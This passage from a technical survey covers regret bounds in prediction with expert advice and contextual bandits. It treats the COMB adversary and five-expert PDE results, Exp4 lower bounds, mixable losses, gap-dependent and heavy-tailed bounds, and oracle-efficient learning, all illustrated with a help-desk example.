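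*Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2016) shows that Hedge's worst-case regret matches its upper bound of $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. Other algorithms do much better when $N$ is small, but not when $N$ is large.

### Exact play with a few policies

Independent coins are a poor strategy for an adversary facing a learner with only two policies, because both policies have the same loss in about half the rounds, and those rounds add nothing to the regret. Over 10,000 rounds, independent coins force a regret of about 28, while the single coin from Section 1, which makes one policy fail and the other succeed, forces about 40. By Cover's result, the adversary cannot do better than the single coin in a long game. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) proves that for every T, the smallest regret a learner can guarantee is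 within a constant of $\sqrt{T/(2\pi)}$.

Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) explain in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* that a good adversary gives every policy the same expected loss in each round, so every learner has the same expected loss against it. The learner's expected regret is then the expected gap between the average policy's total loss and the best policy's, and the adversary only has to make this gap as large as possible.

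While one policy is alone in the lead, the regret stays the same on average, because the leader's expected loss is the same as everyone else's. When two policies are tied for the lead and the adversary makes one fail and the other succeed, the lowest total doesn't rise but the average total rises by 1/2, so the regret grows by 1/2. The adversary therefore wants as many ties for the lead as possible. With two policies, the difference between their totals is a random walk that moves up or down by 1 in each round. Over 10,000 rounds it is at zero about 80 times on average, and each time adds 1/2, which gives the regret of 40.

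With more policies, the adversary can choose which ones succeed together. Gravin and colleagues proposed a strategy called COMB. In each round, the adversary ranks the policies from lowest to highest total loss and flips a fair coin. On heads, it assigns loss 0 to the policies ranked 1, 3, 5 and so on, and loss 1 to the rest. On tails, it swaps these losses. COMB does not depend on the learner's choices, so an oblivious adversary can play it.

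Gravin and colleagues also computed exactly optimal play for games of limited length. With four or more policies, the optimal adversary had no simple description, and its choices depended on the totals as well as their order. But the regret from COMB approached the optimum as the games grew longer. They conjectured that this is true for any number of policies.

They proved it for two and three policies when the game ends with the same small probability after each round. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Gabillon proved it for three policies and a known horizon in *Near Minimax Optimal Players for the Finite-Time 3-Expert Prediction Problem*. Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang then settled the case of four policies.

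The best learner for two or three policies follows each policy with the probability that that policy would finish in the lead if the adversary played optimally from then on. Suppose one of two policies is ahead by 50 in a game of 10,000 rounds. The best learner follows the leader with probability 0.72 when 7,500 rounds remain, 0.84 when 2,500 remain and almost 1 when 100 remain. Hedge, tuned for 10,000 rounds, follows the leader with probability 0.76 in all three cases. Gravin and colleagues prove that no version or mixture of multiplicative weights reproduces the best learner.

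### Five policies and more

Chase (2019), in *Experimental Evidence for Asymptotic Non-Optimality of Comb Adversary Strategy*, found the first evidence against the conjecture. He computed the exact regret for five policies and up to 350 rounds, and compared COMB with a pattern that groups the policies ranked 1 and 3 against those ranked 2, 4 and 5. The new pattern already forced more regret than COMB at five rounds, and its advantage grew as fast as the square root of T.

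In 2026 mathematicians proved that the new pattern is the best one for five policies. The proofs use a differential equation that Drenska and Kohn derived for very long games. Let $x_i$ be the learner's regret so far against policy i, let τ be the time left (both suitably scaled), and let $U(\tau, x)$ be the final regret if both sides play optimally from there. When no time is left, U is the largest of the $x_i$. Before that,

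$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial \tau} = \frac12 \max_{v \in \{0,1\}^N} v^\top \nabla^2 U\, v.$$

The pattern v has a 1 for each policy in one group and a 0 for each policy in the other. When the adversary flips a coin to choose between the groups, the standings move a random step forwards or backwards along v. This raises U on average, in proportion to its curvature along v, so the adversary picks the pattern with the greatest curvature.

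Calder and Drenska (2026), in *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE*, solved the five-expert problem for games that end at random. They assumed that the pattern 10100 is always best, solved the resulting equation, and then verified that no other pattern ever has a greater curvature. The verification reduced to 21 inequalities in one variable, which they proved by computer and checked in the proof assistant Lean. Bayraktar, Ekren and Kolliopoulos (2026), in *Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping*, independently found the same solution using random processes, with a proof that doesn't rely on a computer. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem*, extended the result to a known horizon, where the smallest regret is about $0.692\sqrt T$.

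| Policies | Regret forced by independent coins | Smallest regret any learner can guarantee | Hedge's bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 28 | 40 | 59 |
| 3 | 42 | 53 | 74 |
| 4 | 51 | 63 | 83 |
| 5 | 58 | 69 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 162 | between 162 and 186 | 186 |

All of these numbers are for 10,000 rounds, and they leave out terms that become negligible in long games.

For five policies, COMB is an optimal choice only when the top two are tied and the third and fourth are tied. This doesn't quite refute the conjecture, which is about games that start with all policies tied. COMB is still an optimal choice at that starting position, although play may move to positions where it isn't. Calder and Drenska announce a proof that, for five or more policies, playing COMB throughout a game that starts tied is not optimal either, but as of November 2026 the proof was still in preparation.

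With six or more policies, no fixed pattern is best in every position, as Calder and Drenska proved in October 2026. Suppose some pattern were best in every position. When all but five policies are far behind, the game is effectively one with five policies, so the pattern has to begin with 10100. When one policy is far ahead, a best pattern can group at most one other policy with the leader. 10100 already groups one, so every later entry has to be 0. The only remaining candidate is 101000, with more zeros if there are more than six policies. Calder and Drenska rule it out by showing that, where three policies are tied in the lead and the others are tied behind them, it would make U curve too much to satisfy the equation.

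To force more regret than the best single pattern does, the adversary has to choose patterns based on the sizes of the gaps between policies. Drawing at random from several patterns with fixed probabilities doesn't help, and neither does letting the pattern depend on the time left. Chase had seen a sign of this in a game with six policies and 13 rounds, where switching between two patterns gave about 0.001 more regret than the best single one. Nobody knows the best strategy or the exact regret for six policies. Over 10,000 rounds, an adversary that makes a random three of the six fail in each round forces a regret of about 69.4, and Hedge guarantees a regret of at most 94.7.

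COMB's failure matters little when there are many policies. Kobzar, Kohn and Wang showed that in long games COMB forces at least as much regret as fully random losses, for any number of policies. Random losses force regret of nearly $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ when N is large, so the relative gap between COMB and the best strategy shrinks to zero as N grows.

### When the learner sees only one loss

A learner with bandit feedback gets less information than one with full feedback, so its smallest guaranteed regret at the help desk is also at least 162. An adversary can use the fair-coin argument on two of the ten teams and make the other eight always fail. But bandit learners also have to explore, which adds regret, and for more than twenty years nobody knew exactly how the added regret depends on the number of policies.

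The 2002 upper bound for Exp4 grows like $\sqrt{TK\ln N}$, and Kale later reduced this to $\sqrt{TK\ln(N/K)}$. The first lower bound was much smaller, at $\sqrt T(\sqrt K + \sqrt{\ln N})$. Its first term is the regret from having to find the best of K actions, and its second is the fair-coin bound. The lower bound adds the terms for the number of actions and the number of policies, while the upper bounds multiply them.

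Seldin and Lugosi proved a lower bound of order $\sqrt{TK\ln N/\ln K}$ in 2016, which shows that $K$ and $\ln N$ do multiply. The help desk example shows where this expression comes from. Suppose the 10,000 requests are divided into three equal stretches, and the 1,000 rules are the 10 × 10 × 10 ways of choosing one team for each stretch. The learner then faces three separate problems with ten actions each, and what it learns in one is useless in the next. Its regret on each is of order $\sqrt{KT/3}$, so its total regret is about $\sqrt{3KT}$. This matches the lower bound because $\ln 1{,}000/\ln 10 = 3$.

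Seldin and Lugosi conjectured that their bound was tight. Chase and colleagues disproved this in November 2025 by proving a lower bound of order $\sqrt{TK\ln(N/K)}$, which matches Kale's upper bound and so settles the rate. Two earlier papers had proved the same lower bound, but only for learners that choose a policy before seeing the round's recommendations. This class includes Exp4 but not the halving algorithm.

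| Formula | Role | Help desk, ignoring constants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\sqrt T(\sqrt K + \sqrt{\ln N})$ | lower bound before 2016 | 579 |
| $\sqrt{TK\ln N/\ln K}$ | lower bound of Seldin and Lugosi | 548 |
| $\sqrt{TK\ln(N/K)}$ | upper bound of Kale, lower bound of Chase and colleagues | 679 |
| $\sqrt{TK\ln N}$ | upper bound for Exp4 | 831 |

The formulas describe how regret grows, so the numbers are not guarantees. The oldest lower bound is higher than the 2016 one at this size, but with a million rules it is lower, at 688 compared with 775.

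### Hiding the best policy in a batch

The proof of Chase and colleagues turns regret into a search problem, in four steps.

The adversary divides the policies into k batches of n policies each, where k is about K/2, and gives each batch its own two actions. At the help desk it could use four pairs of teams, with 249 rules for each pair. In every round one team of each pair succeeds and the other fails, and each rule recommends one of its two teams at random. In an ordinary batch every rule is right half of the time. One batch may be special, meaning that it contains a rule that is right with probability 1/2 + ε. There is also a spare team that fails with probability 1/2 − ε/2, so that there is a best choice even if no batch is special. If there is a special batch, every round that the learner spends outside it adds at least ε/2 to its regret on average. To keep its regret below εT/1000,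 the learner must spend most of its time in the special batch, so an observer could identify that batch from the learner's choices.

Suppose the learner only has to decide whether a given batch is special. It has nothing to explore within the batch, since one team's failure implies the other's success. The difficulty is that ordinary rules can do well by luck, as in the fair-coin argument. After t rounds the special rule is ahead by about εt, but the luckiest of n ordinary rules is ahead by about $\sqrt{t\ln n/2}$, so the special rule stands out only once t is of order $\ln n/\varepsilon^2$. The proof makes this precise by bounding the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two cases, a measure of how different they are statistically, by $((1+4\varepsilon^2)^t - 1)/n$. This bound stays small until t reaches about $\ln n/(4\varepsilon^2)$.

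Rounds spent in one batch give no information about the others, so the learner needs of order $k\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to find the special batch. Earlier arguments for this step worked only for restricted learners. If every batch produced new recommendations in every round, a learner could look at all the recommendations before choosing and visit each batch only when its recommendations were informative. The adversary prevents this by keeping a batch's recommendations fixed until the learner next picks one of its teams.

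**The resulting regret.** The adversary sets ε to a small constant times $\sqrt{k\ln n/T}$, so that finding the special batch takes longer than the game lasts. The learner's regret is then of order $\varepsilon T$, or $\sqrt{Tk\ln n}$. Since k is about K/2 and n is about 2N/K, this is of order $\sqrt{TK\ln(N/K)}$. At the help desk, ε would be about 0.0036, and the search would take at least 50,000 requests.

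The constants in the proof are so small that its lower bound on regret for these four batches is only about 0.004 of a request. The fair-coin bound of 162 is far more informative at this size. The theorem settles how regret grows with T, K and N, but the best guarantee for the help desk could still be anywhere between 162 and Exp4's 1,175.

The theorem requires at least twice as many policies as actions. If there are fewer policies than actions, the rate is $\sqrt{TN}$, because the learner can treat each policy as a slot machine. The theorem also requires at least $K\ln(N/K)$ rounds, which is about 46 in the help desk example. In shorter games the unavoidable regret is proportional to $T$.

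These bounds are for the worst list of policies, and a particular list can be easier. Eldowa and colleagues prove lower bounds for some lists of policies that ignore the context. Suppose each of nine policies flips a coin between its own team and a tenth team that all nine share. Over 10,000 requests, the paper's lower bound on regret is about 12, and its upper bound for Exp4 is about 445. Both grow as the square root of T, so the factor between them stays the same.

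Repeating a batch's recommendations until the learner returns requires an adaptive adversary. Under full feedback, an oblivious adversary can force as much regret as an adaptive one, but Gravin and colleagues note that nobody knew whether this is true under bandit feedback. Earlier lower bounds, including the one from 2016, hold even against an oblivious adversary. Chase and colleagues conjecture that theirs does too, and suggest that the oblivious construction in Ito's earlier paper would be enough to prove it.

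## How regret depends on the kind of losses

Most of the regret bounds so far grow like the square root of T, and Section 5 showed that no algorithm can avoid this when the losses can be any numbers between 0 and 1. Regret can stop growing if the learner's answers are scored differently or if the losses follow a helpful pattern. It grows more slowly when learning algorithms play against each other, which a later section covers, and faster when the losses can be very large.

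### Forecasts scored by logarithmic loss

Suppose the help desk states a probability that a request is urgent, instead of declaring it urgent or not. Its logarithmic loss is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.105 when q is 0.9, 0.693 when q is 0.5, and infinite when q is 0. Hedge's proof fails here because logarithmic loss has no upper limit.

Each of the N policies also states a probability. Write $q_t(\pi)$ for the probability that policy π gave to what happened in round t. The learner starts with weights w(π) that sum to 1 and forecasts the weighted average of the policies' probabilities. After each round it multiplies every weight by $q_t(\pi)$ and rescales the weights to sum to 1, which is Bayes' rule. The probability it gives to the outcome of round t is therefore

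$$q_t = \frac{\sum_\pi w(\pi)\,q_1(\pi)\cdots q_t(\pi)}{\sum_\pi w(\pi)\,q_1(\pi)\cdots q_{t-1}(\pi)}.$$

When we multiply these fractions over all rounds, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves

$$q_1 q_2\cdots q_T = \sum_\pi w(\pi)\,q_1(\pi)\cdots q_T(\pi) \;\ge\; w(\pi^*)\,q_1(\pi^*)\cdots q_T(\pi^*).$$

Taking −ln of both sides shows that the learner's total loss exceeds that of π* by at most ln(1/w(π*)). With equal starting weights, the regret is at most ln N, regardless of the outcomes or the number of requests. For 1,000 forecasters, this bound is about 6.9.

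For example, suppose one forecaster always gives "urgent" a probability of 0.8 and another always gives it 0.2. The learner's first forecast is 0.5. If the first request is urgent, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the second forecast is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the second request is also urgent, the learner has given the two outcomes a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34, which is the average of the two forecasters' joint probabilities, 0.64 and 0.04.

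Under log loss, no learner can guarantee regret below ln N in general. Take nine requests, each with two possible answers, and 512 forecasters, each certain of a different sequence of answers. The learner's probabilities for the 512 sequences sum to 1, so it gives some sequence a probability of at most 1/512. If that sequence occurs, the learner loses at least ln 512, while the forecaster that predicted it loses nothing.

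The same cancellation works for infinitely many forecasters, with an integral in place of the sum. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) uses it to restate a 2005 result of Kakade and Ng on logistic regression. Each forecaster is a setting of d numerical parameters, and the regret grows in proportion to d times the logarithm of the number of rounds.

### Mixable losses

Vladimir Vovk extended this result to a wider family of losses, which he treats in *A game of prediction with expert advice* (1998). For any losses, the quantity

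$$-\frac1\eta\ln\sum_\pi P_t(\pi)\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(\pi)},$$

which AdaHedge uses to set its learning rate (Section 3), adds up over the rounds to at most $S_T(\pi^*) + \ln(1/w(\pi^*))/\eta$. Call it the mix loss. Hedge's regret grows with T because its expected loss can exceed the mix loss by up to η/8 in every round. A loss is η-mixable if a learner can always avoid this excess. That is, whatever the policies forecast and whatever their weights, there is one forecast whose loss is at most the mix loss for every possible outcome. The learner's regret is then at most (ln N)/η for every T.

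Logarithmic loss is 1-mixable because the loss of the weighted average forecast equals the mix loss. *Prediction of Locally Stationary Data Using Expert Advice* (2023) restates Vovk's result that squared error on outcomes between a and b is mixable for every η up to $2/(b-a)^2$. Suppose the help desk codes "urgent" as 1 and "not urgent" as 0, and scores its probabilities by squared error. Then η can be 2, and the regret against 1,000 forecasters is at most 3.5. When the desk had to answer yes or no, Hedge's regret bound was 186 over 10,000 requests.

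The yes-or-no version is not mixable. When two equally weighted rules disagree, the mix loss is $-\frac1\eta\ln\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{2}$, which is below 1/2 for every η > 0. But whatever probability the learner gives to each answer, its expected loss is at least 1/2 on one of the two outcomes. A learner can guarantee constant regret only if the loss is mixable, by a theorem of Chris Watkins that Vovk and Zhdanov prove in an appendix to *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (2007). The smallest constant is ln N divided by the largest η for which the loss is mixable.

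Van Erven, Reid and Williamson (2012), in *Mixability is Bayes Risk Curvature Relative to Log Loss*, derive this η from the lowest expected loss a forecaster can have when the outcome is 1 with known probability p. They compare the curvature of this lowest loss in p with the curvature for logarithmic loss. For squared error, the lowest loss is p(1 − p), with curvature 2. For logarithmic loss, the curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is at least 4. This is always at least twice the curvature for squared error, so η can be 2. For yes-or-no answers, the lowest loss is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which has a sharp corner at p = 1/2, so no positive η works.

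Fair coins also show why squared error is much easier. Suppose the right answers are coin flips, and each of N forecasters says 1/2 + a or 1/2 − a at random. A learner that always says 1/2 loses 1/4 per round. A forecaster loses 1/4 − a + a² when it leans the right way and 1/4 + a + a² when it leans the wrong way. The luckiest forecaster gains about $a\sqrt{2T\ln N}$ from its guesses but loses an extra a²T because its forecasts differ from 1/2. With the best choice of a, its net advantage is about (ln N)/2, which matches the regret bound for η = 2. With yes-or-no answers, the lucky forecaster doesn't have the extra a²T loss.

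Vovk and Zhdanov tested the method on bookmakers' odds, which they converted into probabilities. They scored forecasts by Brier loss, the sum of the squared errors over all possible outcomes, and proved that it is mixable with η = 1 for any number of outcomes. With eight bookmakers and 6,473 English football matches, the learner's total loss could exceed that of the best bookmaker by at most ln 8, or about 2.1. The two totals stayed close throughout, although the best bookmaker kept changing and one bookmaker did clearly worse than the rest. On 10,087 tennis matches with four bookmakers, the bound of ln 4 was fairly tight. A simpler method that averages the bookmakers' forecasts exceeded the best bookmaker's loss by more than ln 4 on the tennis data when it used the learning rate from its own theory. Hedge, which has to pick one bookmaker for each match, did worse than both.

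### When the best policy rarely errs

If the learner must choose one answer, it can still do much better than $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ when some policy makes few mistakes. Let L* be the best policy's total loss. Section 3 gave a limit on the expected mistakes of randomised weighted majority in terms of the penalty β. Setting $\beta = 1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln N/L^*})$ in it gives

$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{2L^*\ln N} + \ln N.$$

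The bound depends on L*, the total loss of the best policy, instead of T because rounds with less variance in the learner's loss add less to the regret. The term ηT/8 in Hedge's bound allows for the largest possible variance, 1/4, in every round. But the variance of a loss between 0 and 1 is at most its mean, so a round in which the learner's expected loss is near zero adds almost nothing to the regret.

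| Mistakes of the best rule in 10,000 requests | Bound on the learner's regret |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 44 |
| 500 | 90 |
| 2,000 | 173 |

Hedge's bound of 186 is smaller only if the best rule makes more than about 2,300 mistakes. The learner needs a rough estimate of L* to choose β, but learning rates that adapt to the losses achieve a bound of the same order without one. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, point out that this kind of bound often still grows like $\sqrt T$ when losses are i.i.d., because L* grows in proportion to T if the best policy fails on, for example, 20% of requests.

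### When one policy is better by a fixed gap

Suppose losses are i.i.d. and the best policy's expected loss is lower than every other policy's by at least Δ. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that Hedge with the decreasing learning rate $\eta_t = 2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$ then has pseudo-regret of at most

$$\frac{4\ln N + 25}{\Delta}$$

for every T. The learner doesn't need to know Δ, or even that there is a gap. With 1,000 rules and Δ = 0.1 the bound is about 526. The general bound for this learning rate, $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, is smaller up to about 40,000 requests, but at a million requests it is about 2,630.

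The proof splits the game into two phases. During roughly the first $8\ln N/\Delta^2$ rounds, about 5,500 in this example, the best policy may trail others by chance, and the general bound limits the regret to a constant multiple of $(\ln N)/\Delta$. After that, the best policy is very likely to lead every other by at least $\Delta t/2$. When it does, its lead multiplied by $\eta_t$ is at least $\Delta\sqrt{t\ln N}$, so the combined probability of all the other policies is at most $Ne^{-\Delta\sqrt{t\ln N}}$. The sum of this bound over all later rounds is finite.

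No algorithm can guarantee a better order than (ln N)/Δ. Mourtada and Gaïffas show that every learner has pseudo-regret of at least (ln N)/(256Δ) on some i.i.d. losses with gap Δ. In the help desk example, this lower bound is only about 0.3.

When Hedge uses a constant learning rate tuned for a known horizon, its regret grows with the horizon even in the easiest case, where one rule never fails and the other 999 always do. Over 10,000 requests the constant rate is 0.074, the good rule takes about 93 requests to reach half of the probability, and the regret is also about 93. Over a million requests the rate is a tenth as large and the regret is about 930. The doubling trick also fails to benefit from the gap between the best rule and the rest, because of its restarts. With the decreasing rate, η starts large and the regret is about 3, whatever the horizon. Mourtada and Gaïffas therefore recommend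 the decreasing rate even when the horizon is known. That seems right unless the losses are expected to be close to the worst case, where the constant rate's guarantee is better by a factor of 1.4.

Regret stays bounded if, at every round $t$ from some round $\tau_0$ on, the best policy's total loss is at least $\Delta t$ lower than every other policy's, even if the losses aren't i.i.d. In Section 2's example of a newly formed team, rule A is ahead of rule B by at least $0.1t$ from request 5,000 on. If no other rule ever does better than B, Mourtada and Gaïffas's theorem limits the regret to about 425, no matter how many requests follow. Elimination had a regret of about 19,500 after 100,000 requests.

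### Many good policies and near-copies

The help desk's list may contain many good rules, and matching the hundredth best may be good enough. Regret against the policy ranked εN-th, where ε is a fraction such as 0.1, is called ε-quantile regret. Hedge's bound on this regret has ln(1/ε) in place of ln N (Section 3). With the best η for ε = 0.1, the bound is about 107 for 10,000 requests.

However, the learner has to know ε to choose the learning rate η. *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts* (2010) adds that the usual proof for decreasing learning rates tracks only one best policy, so it is unclear whether it can take advantage of several good ones. The NormalHedge algorithm, from *A parameter-free hedging algorithm* (2009), has no learning rate to set. In long games its regret is at most about $\sqrt{3T(1+\ln(1/\varepsilon))}$ for every ε at once.

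Squint, introduced in *Second-order Quantile Methods for Experts and Combinatorial Games* (2015), averages over many learning rates instead of choosing one. Let R(π) be the learner's regret against π so far, and V(π) the sum of the squares of the differences between the learner's loss and π's in each round. Squint follows π with probability proportional to

$$\int_0^{1/2} e^{\eta R(\pi) - \eta^2 V(\pi)}\,d\eta.$$

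When the learner's loss exceeds π's by r in a round, the exponential is multiplied by $e^{\eta r-\eta^2r^2}$, which is at most 1 + ηr. Squint's probabilities make the ηr terms cancel when summed over all policies and learning rates, so a suitably weighted total of the exponentials can't grow. A large regret against many policies would make this total grow, so such regret is impossible. *A Short Note on a Variant of the Squint Algorithm* (Luo, 2026) gives the resulting bound, which holds for all ε at once and is of order $\sqrt{V\ln(\ln T/\varepsilon)}$ plus a smaller logarithmic term, where V is the value for the policy ranked εN-th.

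The bound is smaller than Hedge's only when V is much smaller than T. With 1,000 rules, 10,000 requests and ε = 0.001, the bound is about 800 if V = T, and it falls below Hedge's 186 only if V is less than about 330.

V is small when the good policies mostly agree with each other. Suppose 999 rules copy the best rule, except that each makes an extra mistake on a random 2% of requests. Because the gap is only 0.02, Hedge with a decreasing learning rate takes thousands of requests to favour the best rule, and its regret is about 100. But the best rule never does worse than a copy, so every request on which they differ is reliable evidence for the best rule. A learner with η = 1 would have a regret of about 10. Mourtada and Gaïffas construct i.i.d. losses of this kind on which decreasing Hedge has regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, while algorithms whose bounds depend on V have regret of order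 ln N.

Squint's bound needs a separate V for each policy. In 2021 Marinov and Zimmert proved that no algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{V\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$ with a single V that averages over the learner's own probabilities. Freund, Harvey and colleagues (2026) obtain a similar bound in *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* by giving more weight in the average to policies whose influence on the algorithm is changing fastest. For the help desk, a start-up term makes their bound at least 790 even if V = 0, so the bound is informative only in longer games.

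### Why a gap is not enough under bandit feedback

Under bandit feedback with constant policies, a gap of Δ between the best action and the others reduces the regret to order (K/Δ) ln T. When policies depend on the context, the analogous bound of (K ln N)/Δ, up to logarithms of T, is impossible in general, as Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*. For some lists of N policies, every learner has regret of order N/Δ, even if the best action is better than all others by Δ in every context.

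Suppose requests fall into 999 equally common categories. One rule sends everything to team 2, and each of the other 999 rules makes an exception for a different category, which it sends to team 7. Team 2 is better by Δ = 0.1 in every category, except that team 7 may be better by 0.1 in one of them. To check a category, the learner has to send about 1/Δ² = 100 of its requests to team 7, which adds about 10 to the regret. Checking one category gives no information about the others, so checking them all adds about 10,000, whereas the (K ln N)/Δ bound one might hope for would be about 690.

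This matters only in a long game. Over 10,000 requests, a learner that ignores the exceptions misses an improvement on at most ten requests, which adds at most 1 to its regret. Over 100 million requests, ignoring them could add 10,000, as much as checking would.

Foster and colleagues measure this difficulty by the policy disagreement coefficient, θ. For each ε above a chosen minimum, they consider all the policies that differ from the best one on at most a fraction ε of contexts. They compute the probability that at least one of these policies differs from the best one on a random context, and divide it by ε. The largest result is θ. In the example, each rule differs from the best one on about a thousandth of requests, but together they differ from it on all requests, so θ is about 1,000. If instead each rule sent a request to team 7 when it was longer than some number of words, and the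 rules differed only in that number, the rules close to the best one would differ from it only on requests with lengths near its threshold, and θ would be at most 2.

Their algorithm, AdaCB, has expected regret, up to logarithms of T, of at most

$$\min_{\varepsilon>0}\,\max\Big\{\varepsilon\Delta T,\ \frac{\theta(\varepsilon)\,K\ln N}{\Delta}\Big\}$$

without knowing Δ or θ. If θ stays small as ε shrinks, this is the hoped-for (K ln N)/Δ. In the worst case θ is 1/ε, and the bound is of order $\sqrt{TK\ln N}$, like Exp4's. A matching lower bound shows that the dependence on θ is unavoidable for some lists. The analysis assumes i.i.d. contexts and also "realizability", which means that the learner has a list of functions that predict the reward of each action in each context, and one of them is exactly right. Few help desks could be sure of that.

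Girard, Bibaut and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*, dropped realizability and proved the first fast rate against the best policy in a class. Their algorithm chooses the policy with the lowest estimated loss plus a penalty for uncertainty. In the best case its regret is of order $(\ln T)^2$, but three other premises have to hold:

- The contexts and losses are i.i.d.
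- The policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that stay away from 0. Technically, the class must be small when measured by the logarithms of these probabilities.
- A policy whose expected loss R(π) is close to the best must also choose actions with nearly the same probabilities as the best policy. The precise condition is that the variance of π*(A|X)/π(A|X), when π chooses the action A, is at most a constant times $(R(\pi)-R(\pi^*))^\beta$ with β = 1.

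If the last condition holds only with a smaller β, the regret of a finite class grows like $T^{(1-\beta)/(2-\beta)}$, which is $T^{1/3}$ for β = 1/2 and approaches $\sqrt T$ as β approaches 0.

The second premise changes the learner's benchmark. The help desk would have to smooth its 1,000 rules, for instance by making each one pick a random team for 5% of requests. If the best rule fails on 20% of requests and a random team fails on 50%, the smoothed rule fails on 21.5%. These 150 extra failures per 10,000 requests don't add to regret because the benchmark has them too. The smoothed rules also explore all the time, so the learner can avoid the N/Δ term in the example with 999 categories. The fast rate is therefore most useful where every acceptable policy already includes some randomness.

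### Losses that are sometimes very large

An investor who divides money among trading strategies faces occasional losses far larger than usual. Section 3 noted that no learner can guarantee low regret if a single loss can be arbitrarily large. Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, allow unbounded losses but limit how often they can be large. For some number m between 1 and 2 (excluding 1), the average of |loss| to the power m is at most v in every round. A smaller m allows more extreme losses. Under full feedback, the smallest pseudo-regret that a learner can guarantee is of order

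$$(vT)^{1/m}\,(\ln N)^{1-1/m}.$$

When m = 2, this is the familiar $\sqrt{vT\ln N}$. The table gives the formula's value, ignoring constants, for v = 1, N = 1,000 policies and T = 10,000 rounds.

| m | Regret | Increase in T that halves the regret per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 263 | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 884 | 8 times |
| 1.1 | 5,160 | 2,048 times |

A gap also helps less, because the whole difference between two policies can come from rare, very large losses. The best possible regret with gap Δ is of order $(v/\Delta)^{1/(m-1)}\ln N$. For v = 1, Δ = 0.1 and N = 1000, that is 69 if m = 2 but 691 if m = 1.5. To see where this comes from, suppose the worse policies lose an extra amount L with probability Δ/L, so that their average extra loss is Δ. Under the condition on the losses, L can be as large as about $(v/\Delta)^{1/(m-1)}$. The learner needs about (L/Δ) ln N rounds to find out which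 of the N policies is best, and its regret grows by up to Δ in each round, which gives a total of about L ln N.

The learner can achieve the best order without knowing m or v. Earlier algorithms by Moulin and colleagues, designed for m = 2, ignored extremely large losses when updating the weights but still counted their squares when setting the learning rate. A single huge loss could therefore keep the learning rate too low for a long time. When m is 1.5, this multiplies the regret by at least about $N^{1/6}$, up to logarithmic factors, or roughly 3 for 1,000 policies. Shibukawa and Ito's algorithm avoids this by counting a large deviation in proportion to its size instead of its square. Genalti and colleagues proved in 2024 that under bandit feedback, without further assumptions, no algorithm can match the best rate unless it knows both m and v.

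## Policy classes too large to list

The regret bounds of Hedge and Exp4 grow with ln N, but both algorithms store and update a weight for each of the N policies. This is easy with 1,000 rules. But suppose the help desk's software records 30 yes-or-no facts about each request, such as whether it mentions an outage or arrived at night. The manager wants to compete with every rule for deciding whether a request is urgent by asking a few questions about these facts, where the next question may depend on earlier answers.

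| Questions per request | Different rules | Hedge's regret bound for 10,000 requests | Memory at 8 bytes per weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62 | 144 | 496 bytes |
| 2 | 101,852 | 240 | 0.8 megabytes |
| 3 | about 250 billion | 362 | 2 terabytes |
| 4 | about 10^24 | 526 | 9 trillion terabytes |

With three questions, a regret of 362 would still be a good result, but Hedge would need about four minutes per request at a billion updates per second. With four questions, no computer could store the weights.

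### Optimisation oracles

The usual way around this is to reach the policies only through an optimisation oracle. This is a subroutine that takes a list of cases, each with a context and a loss for every action, and returns the policy in the class with the lowest total loss on that list. (Some versions return only the lowest total.)

An oracle can be much faster than scoring every policy. With three questions, the oracle can take each possible first question and separately find the best follow-up for the requests answered "yes" and the best follow-up for those answered "no". For 10,000 past requests, the whole search takes about 240 million steps, while scoring all the rules would take about 2.5 quadrillion. Other classes have no such shortcut. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) notes that the exact problem is usually intractable, so practical systems use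 approximate oracles. The theorems below assume exact answers.

An oracle lets the learner follow the leader with little computation. But an adversary can exploit that strategy (Section 3), so the question is whether an oracle also helps a learner that needs protection against arbitrary losses.

### Against arbitrary losses, an oracle leaves √N

Hazan and Koren (2015) prove in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* that a learner with N policies needs on the order of √N steps to bring its average regret below 1/2, even if it can look up any policy's loss on any case in one step and call the oracle in one step. Hedge needs on the order of N steps.

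In their proof, N = n² and the policies form n groups of n. Each group contains one good policy, which the adversary picks at random. In round t, the good policies of groups t to n have loss 0 and all other policies have loss 1, so the good policy of the last group has loss 0 in every round. If the learner calls the oracle after round t, the oracle can correctly return the good policy of group t, which has had loss 0 so far but will have loss 1 in every later round. To avoid a loss in the next round, the learner has to find a good policy in a later group by checking policies individually. Hazan and Koren show that this takes at least n/4 checks on average, which is about 125,000 for 250 billion rules. They prove a similar bound for yes-or-no answers.

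They also give an algorithm that needs only about √N steps. It draws roughly √N policies at random, and one of them is very likely to be among the last √N policies to take the lead. The learner competes with the random sample until that policy loses the lead for good. After that, the learner has at most √N leaders to track, and the oracle identifies each one as it appears.

The constants are large, however. For 250 billion rules and an average regret of 0.1, the proof requires about 280 trillion rounds. Hedge reaches that regret in about 1,300 rounds of 250 billion updates each, about 330 trillion in total, so the guaranteed saving matters only for larger classes.

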